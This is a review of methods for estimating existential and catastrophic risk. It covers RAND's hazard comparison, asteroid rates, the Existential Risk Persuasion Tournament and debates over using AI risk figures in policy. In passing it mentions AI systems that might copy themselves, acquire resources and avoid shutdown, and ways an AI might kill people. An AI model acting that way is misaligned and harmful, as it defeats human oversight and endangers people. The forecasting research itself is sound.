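In simulations published by the Center for Global Development (2023), a pandemic as deadly as covid-19 has a 2% to 3% chance of happening each year, which implies an 87% to 95% chance of at least one within a century. The modellers acknowledge substantial uncertainty about the rarest and largest events, which are the ones that matter for extinction.

*A Critique of Pandemic Catastrophe Modeling* raises the more general problem that such models fail to separate natural variability from lack of knowledge. Suppose the true rate of such pandemics is exactly 2.5% a year. A 40-year period would contain one on average, but there would be a 37% chance of none and a 26% chance of two or more. No research can remove this variability. Uncertainty about whether the true rate is instead 1% or 5% comes from lack of knowledge. Running a million more simulations would describe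 the variability very precisely but would not reduce uncertainty about the true rate.

### RAND's comparison of six hazards

In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, Congress asked for a broader assessment covering the next 30 years. According to Pielke (2024) in *Global Existential Risks*, the act defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction, and global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could significantly harm or set back human civilisation worldwide. The Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency commissioned the assessment from a RAND Corporation research centre.

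Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, applied a common set of questions to six hazards. For each one they described how the catastrophe could come about, what it would do, what might reduce the risk and how good the evidence was. Their summary gives these verdicts:

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | Global devastation about once in 10 million years | Geological record of major impacts; observations of nearby objects |
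| Supervolcanoes | A supereruption about once in 15,000 years | Clear evidence that they happen; incomplete records and poor knowledge of global effects |
| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming above 4°C | Robust near-term temperature predictions; less certainty about later decades and tipping points |
| Nuclear war | Other people's estimates for this century, from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood; indirect effects less so |
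| Pandemics | No figure | Strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase; little on accidents or engineered diseases |
| AI | No figure | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

None of these figures is a probability of extinction. Willis and colleagues give two reasons for not focusing on probabilities. First, the evidence is sparse, and they would have low confidence in any probability for the newest or least understood risks. Second, ranking the six hazards by probability would hide more than it revealed, because they arise from such different processes.

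Beard, Rowe and Fox wanted researchers to use structured elicitation more often, but Willis and colleagues think that even structured elicitation would probably be inadequate for very new or very poorly understood risks. This is a strong objection to treating a panel's median as a measurement, but a weaker one to convening a panel at all, because experts who exchange reasons may still find out which step they disagree about, which is what Willis and colleagues want to know about each hazard.

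Reviewers who leave out probabilities still have to judge how large the risks are. Willis and colleagues conclude that global catastrophic risk as a whole has been increasing. They expect the risk from asteroids and volcanoes to stay constant or fall over the next decade and the other risks apparently to rise, although they are very unsure about AI. To combine these trends, a reader has to assume that any fall in the first group is smaller than the rise in the second. That assumption is almost certainly true, but it is still a rough comparison of probabilities.

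Some of the published figures are incomplete. The summary's climate entry gives a 1% chance of more than 4°C of warming but no period or emissions path, so it is hard to compare with Xu and Ramanathan's 5% chance of more than 5°C within eight decades. The two figures can't both be right for the same period and emissions, because the chance of exceeding 4°C can't be lower than the chance of exceeding 5°C.

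Their vocabulary can also confuse readers familiar with other work on risk. They use "aleatory" for uncertainty that research could resolve, and "epistemic" for uncertainty about things nobody can know, such as the true probability of nuclear war. Risk analysts usually use the words almost the other way round, with "aleatory" for chance variation and "epistemic" for ignorance that research might reduce.

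### Why asteroids allow firmer estimates

The asteroid entry in RAND's summary is the most detailed of the six, with a frequency for each of three sizes. Converted to the act's 30-year period, with constant rates, the figures look like this:

| Diameter | Damage | Average interval | Chance in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 metres | A city | 100 years | 26% |
| About 300 metres | A country | 100,000 years | 0.03% |
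| About 3 kilometres | Worldwide | 10 million years | 0.0003% |

Evidence about impact risk comes from geologists, who study the traces of past impacts, and astronomers, who observe objects that might hit the Earth in future. An error in dating craters wouldn't affect the astronomers' observations, so the two kinds of evidence support each other as two independent safety arguments do.

Astronomers can also improve on the long-run average by tracking individual objects. If they have found nine-tenths of the large asteroids that come near the Earth and calculated that none of these will hit it this century, the risk for the century is only about a tenth of what the average suggests, apart from comets and any errors in the calculated orbits. Nuclear analysts cannot rule out most possible wars by a comparable search.

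Estimates of how often supereruptions occur vary widely, even though volcanoes leave a geological record. RAND's figure of one in 15,000 years is about three times the highest yearly rate implied by Harris's range for the next eruption, and about 48 times the lowest. Willis and colleagues attribute the uncertainty partly to incomplete geological records and inadequate monitoring. The asteroid estimates don't differ this much, and the figure of one in 10 million for a large impact agrees with the example that Rowe and Beard took from the asteroid literature.

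The hazard-specific findings therefore support grading extrapolation separately for each hazard, rather than giving it a single grade as the 2020 review did. A Low for rigour seems fair for nuclear crises and for pandemics far larger than any on record, but not for asteroids. The High grade for adapted models is also better justified for asteroid orbits than for climate change or pandemics, whose outcomes depend on how people respond.

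Baum's survey of asteroid research found that the human consequences of an impact remain a major uncertainty. Willis and colleagues rated their confidence in each step from a hazard to its final outcome. They have high confidence that extinction would be permanent, which is true by definition, and that humanity can recover from events short of a catastrophe. They have medium confidence in their understanding of how people recover from catastrophes, because there are historical cases. They have low confidence in the other steps, including the one from a disaster to collapse or extinction.

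### Stating likelihood and confidence separately

RAND's confidence ratings resemble the IPCC's, which run from very low to very high and accompany its statements of likelihood. For rare catastrophes, the useful terms on the IPCC's likelihood scale are the lower ones: "unlikely" (at most 33%), "very unlikely" (at most 10%) and "exceptionally unlikely" (at most 1%).

In the IPCC's form, the 2008 Oxford survey's estimate for engineered pandemics might read:

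> Human extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100 is very unlikely (survey median 2%). Confidence in this estimate is very low because the only evidence is an informal survey and models whose final step is a guess, and the results differ by a factor of more than 200.

"Very unlikely" covers both the survey's 2% and the much lower results from Millett and Snyder-Beattie's model of laboratory research. "Exceptionally unlikely" would have excluded the 2%, and the evidence is too weak to justify that. Readers also learn from the sentence on evidence that the 2% could easily move in either direction.

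Extinction from natural causes would get a different pair of ratings. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* uses humanity's long survival to limit the risk from hazards that our ancestors also faced. If the yearly risk had been constant at 1 in 67,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would have been about 5%, so the true risk is probably lower, below about 0.15% a century. An assessor could call natural extinction this century "exceptionally unlikely" with high confidence if she makes some allowance for the anthropic shadow. She should be less confident about natural pandemics, for Manheim's reasons, since early humans did not live in cities or travel by air.

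People may misread a low confidence rating as reassurance. Willis and colleagues warn that low confidence is not a proxy for low probability, and means only that the current understanding could easily change. If a risk is rated "very unlikely, very low confidence", the low confidence is a reason for policymakers to be less reassured by the "very unlikely".

An author who plans to give a confidence rating should still apply Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's correction for flawed arguments, because a reader may use the estimate and ignore the rating. She should then rate her confidence in the corrected figure.

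## Whether structured forecasting has produced better evidence since 2022

In their 2020 review, Beard, Rowe and Fox asked researchers to use more structured elicitation and noted that superforecasters had not yet tried to predict extinction. Superforecasters did so in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was six times the superforecasters', and months of debate barely narrowed the gap. In 2025 the Institute checked the forecasts whose outcomes were known and found that the participants with the best short-term records were neither more nor less worried about long-term risks than the others.

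### The participants and the stages

The tournament had 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. According to Williams, who wrote up the results on biological risk with the Institute, the superforecasters had either earned that label in a 2015 study or done very well in later short-run tournaments held by the company Good Judgment Inc. The Institute recruited the experts through advertisements and by contacting university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk. Fourteen of the experts specialised in biological risk, and eight of those were graduate students. Williams warns that the fourteen are not a representative sample of specialists in the field.

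Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted two facts from the full report. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members prioritize existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Also, 51% of the experts dropped out, while 19% of the superforecasters did. The experts who finished may therefore have been unusually interested in existential risk, and probably unusually worried about it.

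*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the tournament worked. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the members of the merged groups debated again and submitted new individual forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions. Each team also wrote a summary of its best arguments for high and low forecasts.

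This is close to the IDEA protocol that Beard and colleagues recommended, and the repeated rounds resemble those of a Delphi study.

### Reciprocal scoring

The organisers could reward accuracy on questions that would resolve within a few years. For dates after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other people's forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had made the case for this method shortly before the tournament.

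Suppose a forecaster enters 5% as her own forecast of the chance of extinction by 2100, and 1% as her prediction of the superforecasters' median. If their median is 1%, her prediction gets a perfect score as soon as the answers are in, without anyone having to wait until 2100.

In the basic version, the organisers divide skilled forecasters into two teams and ask each team to predict the other's median forecast. If a forecaster can't communicate with the other team but knows that its members are careful and well informed, her best way to predict their answer may be to work out the right answer herself. The method fails if forecasters have an easier way to match the other team. If everyone expects everyone else to write 1%, they can all write 1% without thinking and get perfect scores. The organisers therefore need rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical.

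Even with good rules, reciprocal scoring can't correct a mistake that everyone shares. If the true risk is 0.1% and all the other forecasters believe it is 3%, a forecaster who knows this gets the best score by predicting 3%. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock call such measures a "silver standard" and reserve "gold standard" for comparison with real outcomes. They recommend trusting a silver-standard measure only where it has been shown to reduce noise or bias, or to predict things that can be checked.

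In the tournament, people with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, compares the top fifth of scorers in each group with the whole group. For extinction from AI by 2100, the median estimate was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.38% among all superforecasters. Among AI experts, it was 0.24% for the top fifth, which had only five people, and 3% for the whole group.

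There is some evidence that reciprocal scores go with accuracy on short-range questions, which lends some support to the superforecasters' lower figures. But Hadshar points out that the superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community who have often discussed forecasts with one another, so they may already know what their colleagues think. Forecasters who assume that others share their views will also score well if their views are typical.

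### Estimates by group and hazard

The Institute defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. These definitions specify the event, severity and period, which many earlier authors left vague, but they don't match existential risk exactly. A disaster that left a million survivors who never rebuilt civilisation would count as a catastrophe but not as extinction.

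These are the median estimates for 2100:

| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The experts in the first two rows specialize in the hazard listed, about 30 in AI and 13 in nuclear weapons. The superforecasters' median estimates for natural disasters were 0.05% for a catastrophe and 0.0043% for extinction.

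The Institute kept questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament because it feared that a written discussion might give somebody dangerous ideas. It asked these questions only in surveys before and after the tournament, without requesting reasons. In the later survey, the superforecasters gave a 0.012% chance of extinction from natural and engineered pathogens combined, and seven biorisk experts gave about 1%. These figures are ordinary survey answers, although the respondents had taken part in a structured exercise.

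The nuclear experts thought a nuclear catastrophe was twice as likely as the superforecasters did. The groups also differed on how likely such a catastrophe would be to end in extinction. Dividing each group's median probability of extinction by its median probability of catastrophe gives roughly 2% for the superforecasters and 7% for the experts. In its post on nuclear risk, the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the groups may disagree more about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, than about the chance of war. Baum's distinction between the probability of an event and its severity applies here, because a study of how wars begin would not resolve most of this disagreement.

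The nuclear results also suggest that knowledge of nuclear weapons isn't the only reason experts gave higher estimates. Generalists in existential risk put the chance of nuclear extinction at 0.7%, slightly above the nuclear specialists, while experts in other fields put it at 0.19%. The groups were small, but we would expect this pattern if people who choose to study existential risk tend to be more worried about it.

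The superforecasters' medians for individual causes add up to about 0.47%, less than half of their 1% median for extinction from any cause. Some superforecasters may have added a margin for dangers not among the listed causes. Medians also don't have to add up to the median total, even if each person's answers add up to their own total.

The tournament didn't settle how the hazards rank either. The superforecasters thought extinction from nuclear weapons was about seven times as likely as extinction from engineered pathogens, whereas Toby Ord had put the existential risk from engineered pandemics at about 33 times the risk from nuclear war. Ord used a broader definition and a slightly later date, but those differences alone seem unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

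### Very small probabilities

Many of the superforecasters' estimates were tiny. Their median for extinction from AI by 2030, for example, was one in a million. Morris, who wrote about the Institute's plans for future research, notes that people are bad at judging such small probabilities. They usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but tend to give it too much weight when asked to think about it.

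When the Institute surveyed the public, people who answered in percentages gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction. People who answered in odds gave a median of about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The two versions of the question also included different examples of probabilities, so the choice between percentages and odds may not explain the whole difference.

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, replying to comments on its announcement, thought the wording had probably affected the tournament's participants less, since most of the experts had already thought their views through and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but an effect a thousand times weaker would still change an estimate by a factor of 750, far more than the sixfold gap between the experts' 6% and the superforecasters' 1%. Morris suggests asking people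 whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning, so that they don't have to invent a number with several zeros.

### Why debate changed few minds

The organisers had expected discussion to bring the two groups together, but Morris reports that on the questions where they disagreed most, such as extinction from AI, they disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning. In the published analysis, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

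Karger and colleagues point out that this would be puzzling if participants had been using Bayes' theorem to revise their beliefs as they met new evidence. They think participants were more likely looking for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs, because they had little fear of being embarrassed by an outcome. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

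Both findings could have a more charitable explanation. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous suddenly in the 2040s has no reason to make unusual forecasts for 2024. She could also overestimate how worried other people are because she finds the arguments convincing and assumes others will too.

The format may be partly to blame. Participants who commented on the announcement recalled teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, hastily written notes, and waits of more than a week for feedback. One doubted that comment threads suited such complex subjects. Another spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast and gradually lost motivation.

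The written summaries at least show what the forecasters disagreed about. On nuclear war, some put the historical frequency of a catastrophe at zero, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than 10% of humanity. Others counted every hostile use of a nuclear weapon, which gave one or two events in 77 years. One team noted that such choices could change the estimate by a factor of ten or more. On AI, forecasters with low estimates stressed how hard it would be to kill people in remote places. Those with high estimates listed ways an AI system might do it and argued that it might need to succeed only once.

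Forecasters also used historical records, but did not simply extrapolate from them. Most teams put the historical rate of natural diseases killing over 1% of humanity within five years at between 0.1% and 0.5% a year. The rate they mentioned most often implies a chance of about 20% to 24% by 2100. Most forecasters gave lower figures, apparently because they thought vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance had reduced the danger. A reader who agrees with Manheim about travel and crowded cities can dispute that specific adjustment, whereas the earlier Oxford conference survey gave no reasons for its estimates.

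### The 2025 check of short-term forecasts

By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were known. The Forecasting Research Institute now counts 172 questions in total, apparently because many of the original 59 asked about several dates. It published the results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) and summarised them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

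Experts answering questions in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and another that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that the median beat the trend rule.

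The simple rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. A rule that always predicts no change will look accurate until a catastrophe happens, so its success is no reason to use it to forecast extinction.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

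| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same improvements in AI models lie behind all four of these outcomes, so the evidence favours the experts by much less than the roughly 65 to 1 it would if the outcomes were independent. The experts also expected faster change than the superforecasters did in climate technology, but there they were less accurate. Plants that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts may have expected faster technological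 change in general, which would explain why they did better on AI and worse on climate.

The Institute then compared participants' short-term accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. These track records therefore don't help in choosing between the experts' 6% and the superforecasters' 1%.

The Institute's test doesn't settle Rowe and Beard's doubt about whether short-range accuracy carries over to long-range questions. It examined only whether people who are accurate on short-range questions differ from others in their views about long-term risk. Even if the accurate people had been much less worried than the others, a reader would still have needed a reason to think their skill applied to extinction.

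A correlation near zero may also partly reflect the small number of questions. Luck strongly affects a score based on 38 outcomes, several of them closely related, and obscures any real connection between skill and opinion. More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The results will test forecasts made eight years ahead instead of two, which is much closer to the relevant timescale but still only about a tenth of the way to 2100.

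### The roots of the disagreement about AI

One possible explanation for the gap on AI is that the experts expected advanced AI to arrive sooner. The Institute tested this in a survey after the tournament by asking participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or that had an equally profound effect.

Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when both groups made the same assumption about when AGI arrives, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times as high. The timing of AGI explains some of the superforecasters' low estimates, but most of the gap must come from differing views about what would happen after AGI arrives.

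In April and May 2023 the Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed. Ezra Karger, its research director, described the results in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The concerned group put the risk by 2100 at about 25% and the sceptics at about 0.1%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project, and Karger thinks they largely understood each other's arguments by the end. Their estimates still hardly converged, which makes it less likely that the tournament's format explains its result.

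The researchers also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the groups closer. They asked participants how likely each event was and how they would change their estimates if it did or didn't happen. Learning whether the most informative event had happened would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap.

One of the questions was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that leading AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. But they gave it only about a 1% chance, so they didn't expect to change their minds. A question can therefore do little on average to resolve a disagreement, even if a surprising answer would be very informative.

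Karger concludes that the groups differ in their long-term expectations and in their general view of the world, for example in how well they think governments respond to danger. Consistent with this, tournament participants who gave higher risk estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and pathogens, which suggests that their disagreement isn't only about computer science.

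The two groups agreed on more than their risk estimates for 2100 suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI systems would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. For the next 1,000 years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI and the sceptics gave 30%. Very bad outcomes included extinction, and both the loss of at least half the population and a large fall in wellbeing occurring together.

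The sceptics' two answers show how much a risk estimate can depend on the period it covers. If 0.1% by 2100 reflected a constant yearly risk, the chance over 1,000 years would be only about 1.3%. The 1,000-year question covered more outcomes, which explains some of the difference, but the sceptics evidently expected most of the danger to come after 2100. Quoting their 0.1% as evidence that AI is safe leaves out that later danger.

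### The tournament under the 2020 criteria

The tournament was an unusually ambitious example of what Beard, Rowe and Fox called enhanced solicitation. They graded that method from fairly high for rigour to low for accessibility, and roughly the same grades seem fair for the tournament.

The tournament added rigour by bringing together specialists and generalists, giving them time to think, and preserving more than five million words of their reasoning and discussion. The Institute reported each group's median separately, so readers can see a disagreement that a single consensus figure would have hidden. But the tournament was hard to update. Forecasting ended on 31 October 2022, so the AI estimates do not reflect anything that has happened since, including progress that surprised both groups. The written reasons are also incomplete, because some participants contributed much less than others.

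The tournament measured uncertainty less well. The Institute published confidence intervals for each group's median, which show how precisely the sample estimates that median. A reader could easily mistake them for a measure of how unsure the forecasters were. One commenter found that the upper ends of the intervals for extinction were only two to five times the lower ends. If a thousand people each thought the risk could be anywhere from 0.01% to 10%, but almost all chose 1% as their best guess, the interval around the median would be very narrow. Asking each person for a range as well as a best guess would measure their uncertainty better.

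It scores worst on accessibility, because few research teams could recruit 169 people, keep them working for months and pay them for good forecasts and arguments. The expense would be easier to justify if the exercise had produced agreement or a tested way of choosing between the groups' forecasts.

The evidence from structured forecasting is of mixed use. Participants estimated the risk given the policies they expected governments to adopt, so their figures don't show how much any particular policy would help. Williams and Morris both recommend that future forecasting exercises ask how likely an outcome is under different policies.

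The participants' answers to questions about priorities don't simply follow their probabilities. Hadshar reports that superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe about twice as likely as one caused by AI. Yet they gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers. They put nuclear weapons first only when asked, after the tournament, to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was spending anything on these risks. Hadshar suggests that they considered AI underfunded at current spending levels. The experts also gave AI the largest share of the extra money and research time, although their estimate of extinction from AI differed from the superforecasters' by a factor of eight.

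## Whether weakly supported estimates should guide policy

Governments have to divide money between risks whose size is disputed, and they can also restrict what people and companies do. Since 2021, critics have argued that existential risk estimates are too weak to support such decisions. Defenders reply that people who avoid numbers still judge how large the risks are, only less openly.

Much of the dispute is about AI. Every source on AI in the 2020 review relied at least partly on opinion, yet some published estimates of existential risk from AI are 10% or higher.

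### The argument against using the figures

Cremer and Kemp, who both worked at research institutes that study existential risk, criticised the field in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They warned that putting a number on a risk gives lay readers a false sense of scientific certainty and can hide guesses and value judgements. For example, Toby Ord estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) that there is a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next 100 years. The figure includes catastrophes that people would survive, but journalists have repeatedly reported it as the chance of extinction.

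The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, made a narrower argument. They don't object to AI forecasts as an academic activity, or to companies using them. Their objection is to governments using them, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. A government that imposes costly restrictions owes people a justification that they could not reasonably reject.
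2. A probability can provide one only if it follows from past cases, from a reliable theory, or from the judgement of somebody with a relevant track record.
3. Estimates of extinction from AI have none of these.

They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development on the strength of such estimates.

### Inductive, deductive and subjective estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor call estimates based on past cases inductive. For example, an insurer predicts a driver's accidents from the records of similar drivers, and they suggest that the choice of records might change the result by about 20%. To estimate the risk from AI, people have compared human extinction with the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. None of these comparisons shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

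Deductive estimates come from a model of how something works. Several researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it must match the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption tenuous, and it has no bearing on whether people could control such an AI.

They describe subjective estimates as "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that a forecaster who relies on judgement still needs evidence or a theory, and only avoids explaining how she used it. They point to the spread of answers in the tournament, where a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more and a quarter of the superforecasters put it near zero.

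The methods in the 2020 review fit these classes only roughly:

| Class | Methods in the 2020 review |
|---|---|
| Inductive | Extrapolation |
| Deductive | Analytical arguments; adapted models of physical systems |
| Mixed | Toy models, fault trees and Bayesian networks, which combine a deductive structure with inputs from records or opinion |
| Subjective | Individual opinion, surveys, weighted aggregation, enhanced solicitation, prediction markets |

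The largest difference is in the last row. In their 2020 review, Beard and colleagues graded five subjective methods separately and thought that enhanced solicitation was clearly better than one person's opinion. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that training improves forecasts of political events, but they doubt that any training helps when there is so little evidence. The two positions are compatible because Beard and colleagues asked which methods make the best use of weak evidence, and even the best method could produce an estimate too weakly supported to justify a ban.

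Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Physicists can also use data from nuclear tests to calculate how much dust would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. But Baum's survey of asteroid research suggests that the exception is much better justified for estimates of the impact and the dust than for estimates of whether anyone would survive.

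One of their arguments against using AI risk estimates applies equally to estimates for asteroids and particle colliders, so it can't be what makes the AI estimates unusable. They correctly point out that a careful forecaster allows for the chance that her model is wrong, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg recommended. No model can supply that chance, so her final figure is a guess.

### Whether a track record could help

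A forecaster who can't explain her estimate might still earn trust by forecasting other events accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this doesn't work for extinction risk, because overestimating tiny risks barely worsens a forecaster's accuracy score.

They imagine two forecasters predicting events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that each forecaster would have to make about a trillion forecasts before there was a 95% chance that the first had the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes more heavily, it would take about a hundred million.

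The numbers are this large only if the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, luck affects both scores similarly, and about 100,000 questions would be enough even with the Brier score. A test of only improbable events could be far shorter. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 500 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. If she were right, about five of them should happen, and the chance of seeing none would be under 1%, so researchers could detect her exaggeration.

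The practical conclusion still holds, because nobody has 500 independent questions that resemble extinction from AI. A forecaster who accurately estimated the chances of 500 unlikely election results and accidents would show that she doesn't exaggerate small risks in general, but not that her skill carries over to a technology that doesn't exist yet.

Reciprocal scoring doesn't solve this problem either, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it may work less well in future. The tournament's published medians give later forecasters an obvious number to copy when predicting one another's answers. If later tournaments produce closer agreement, this copying may be the reason.

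### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to think the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk may be more likely to take up forecasting. They also say that a high estimate has become a way to show commitment in the AI safety community. They set aside reasons the estimates might be too low because they think the people asking for restrictions have to prove their case.

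Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends heavily on this decision about the burden of proof. Without it, unreliable estimates could no more show that AI is safe than that it is dangerous. In a comment on the essay, Aryeh Englander objected to their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, asking how they could be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that governments should choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. Englander agreed, but asked whether the same policies should also have to do good if the risk is high.

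His objection is strong. A claim that a policy increases a risk is a claim about probabilities, so it needs evidence too, even if it contains no number. Narayanan and Kapoor could drop the claim and keep the rest of their argument, since a government might still owe people a justification before it restricts them. But the rule would then be a principle about liberty, and a reader who thinks governments have an equally strong duty to protect people from disaster could reject it.

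The podcast Doom Debates replied less successfully in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), accusing Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor object that these particular probabilities have too little support, and they say explicitly that they have no objection in principle to giving probabilities for unique events.

Others argue that ignorance is a reason for caution. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* holds that reasonable people should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligent AI within five years. A critic replied that the probability for any one decade should start far below 1%, because superintelligent AI could arrive in any of so many decades, and that only evidence could raise it. This reply has the same weakness as the principle of indifference, in that the probability depends on how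 many decades the critic includes and whether he treats a decade of heavy investment in AI like any other.

Cremer and Kemp put less weight on liberty and more on who decides. They want recommendations to go through deliberative assemblies and win the approval of ordinary citizens, who would bear the risk. They also cite mathematical work suggesting that a diverse group can solve problems better than a group of individually more accurate people. The argument from diversity is doubtful for estimates of extinction, because the public's answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey changed enormously with the format of the question. The argument for citizens' approval is much stronger, because virologists and computer scientists have no special authority on how much risk other people should accept.

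Distrust of the estimates doesn't settle what a government should do, because the two sets of critics want different policies. Cremer and Kemp criticize *The Precipice* for recommending research on safe AI instead of considering moratoria or citizen surveys, and they think the field too easily dismisses halting dangerous technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development.

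### Why Ord published his figures

Ord asked readers to treat his estimates as showing the right order of magnitude, and said that each could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at about one in ten, which is more than half of his estimate of the total existential risk.

Ord only briefly explains his estimate of a one in ten chance of catastrophe from AI. He started from what he took to be the expert community's view, that AI has about a one in two chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within the century. His estimate therefore implies about a one in five chance of catastrophe if such AI is developed. Cremer and Kemp object that the estimate relies on a survey of machine learning researchers, but a survey about when such AI will arrive could support only the one in two figure. The one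 in five is Ord's own judgement, and a reader who replaced it with one in fifty would get an overall estimate of one in a hundred.

Ord uses numbers mainly because he thinks words are worse. Some people take "highly unlikely" to mean one in four and others one in 50. The meaning also changes with the stakes, because people take the phrase as permission to ignore something, which makes no sense if the event would be a catastrophe. Numbers also make it possible to compare risks in ways that would be hard to express in words alone. For example, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* reports his view that war between great powers contributes more than one percentage point of existential risk over the next century, more than all natural risks combined.

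Ord also wrote that he would "love to be pinned down", so that others could see whether his estimates can be improved. His estimate of one in ten lets readers see exactly what he believes and disagree with it, but he gives too little of his reasoning for them to check how he reached it.

*The case against assigning probabilities to existential risk* replies that writers could choose more specific words. It also argues that the honest range for an unprecedented risk is probably about 1% to 99%, so "grave risk" may be as accurate as anyone can be. But that range is itself a strong numerical claim, since it rules out the superforecasters' estimate for AI. Specific words also need definitions, and the IPCC uses percentages to define its terms.

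Putting a number on a risk doesn't prevent misunderstanding. Lina Khan, then the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor use this to show that people turn numbers back into vague feelings. They say her figure is about a thousand times higher than they would accept from a techno-optimist, which implies a limit of about 0.015%. Still, Khan's number made the disagreement visible, because nobody would have known how much risk she had in mind if she had only called herself an optimist.

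Beard and colleagues argue for putting numbers on risks because society has to set priorities among them. The same argument counts against futurists who describe several possible futures without saying how likely each is. But the need for numbers doesn't make the available ones good.

### What has been added on AI since 2020

Researchers have produced three main kinds of new evidence about AI risk: larger surveys, explicit chains of premises and quantitative models.

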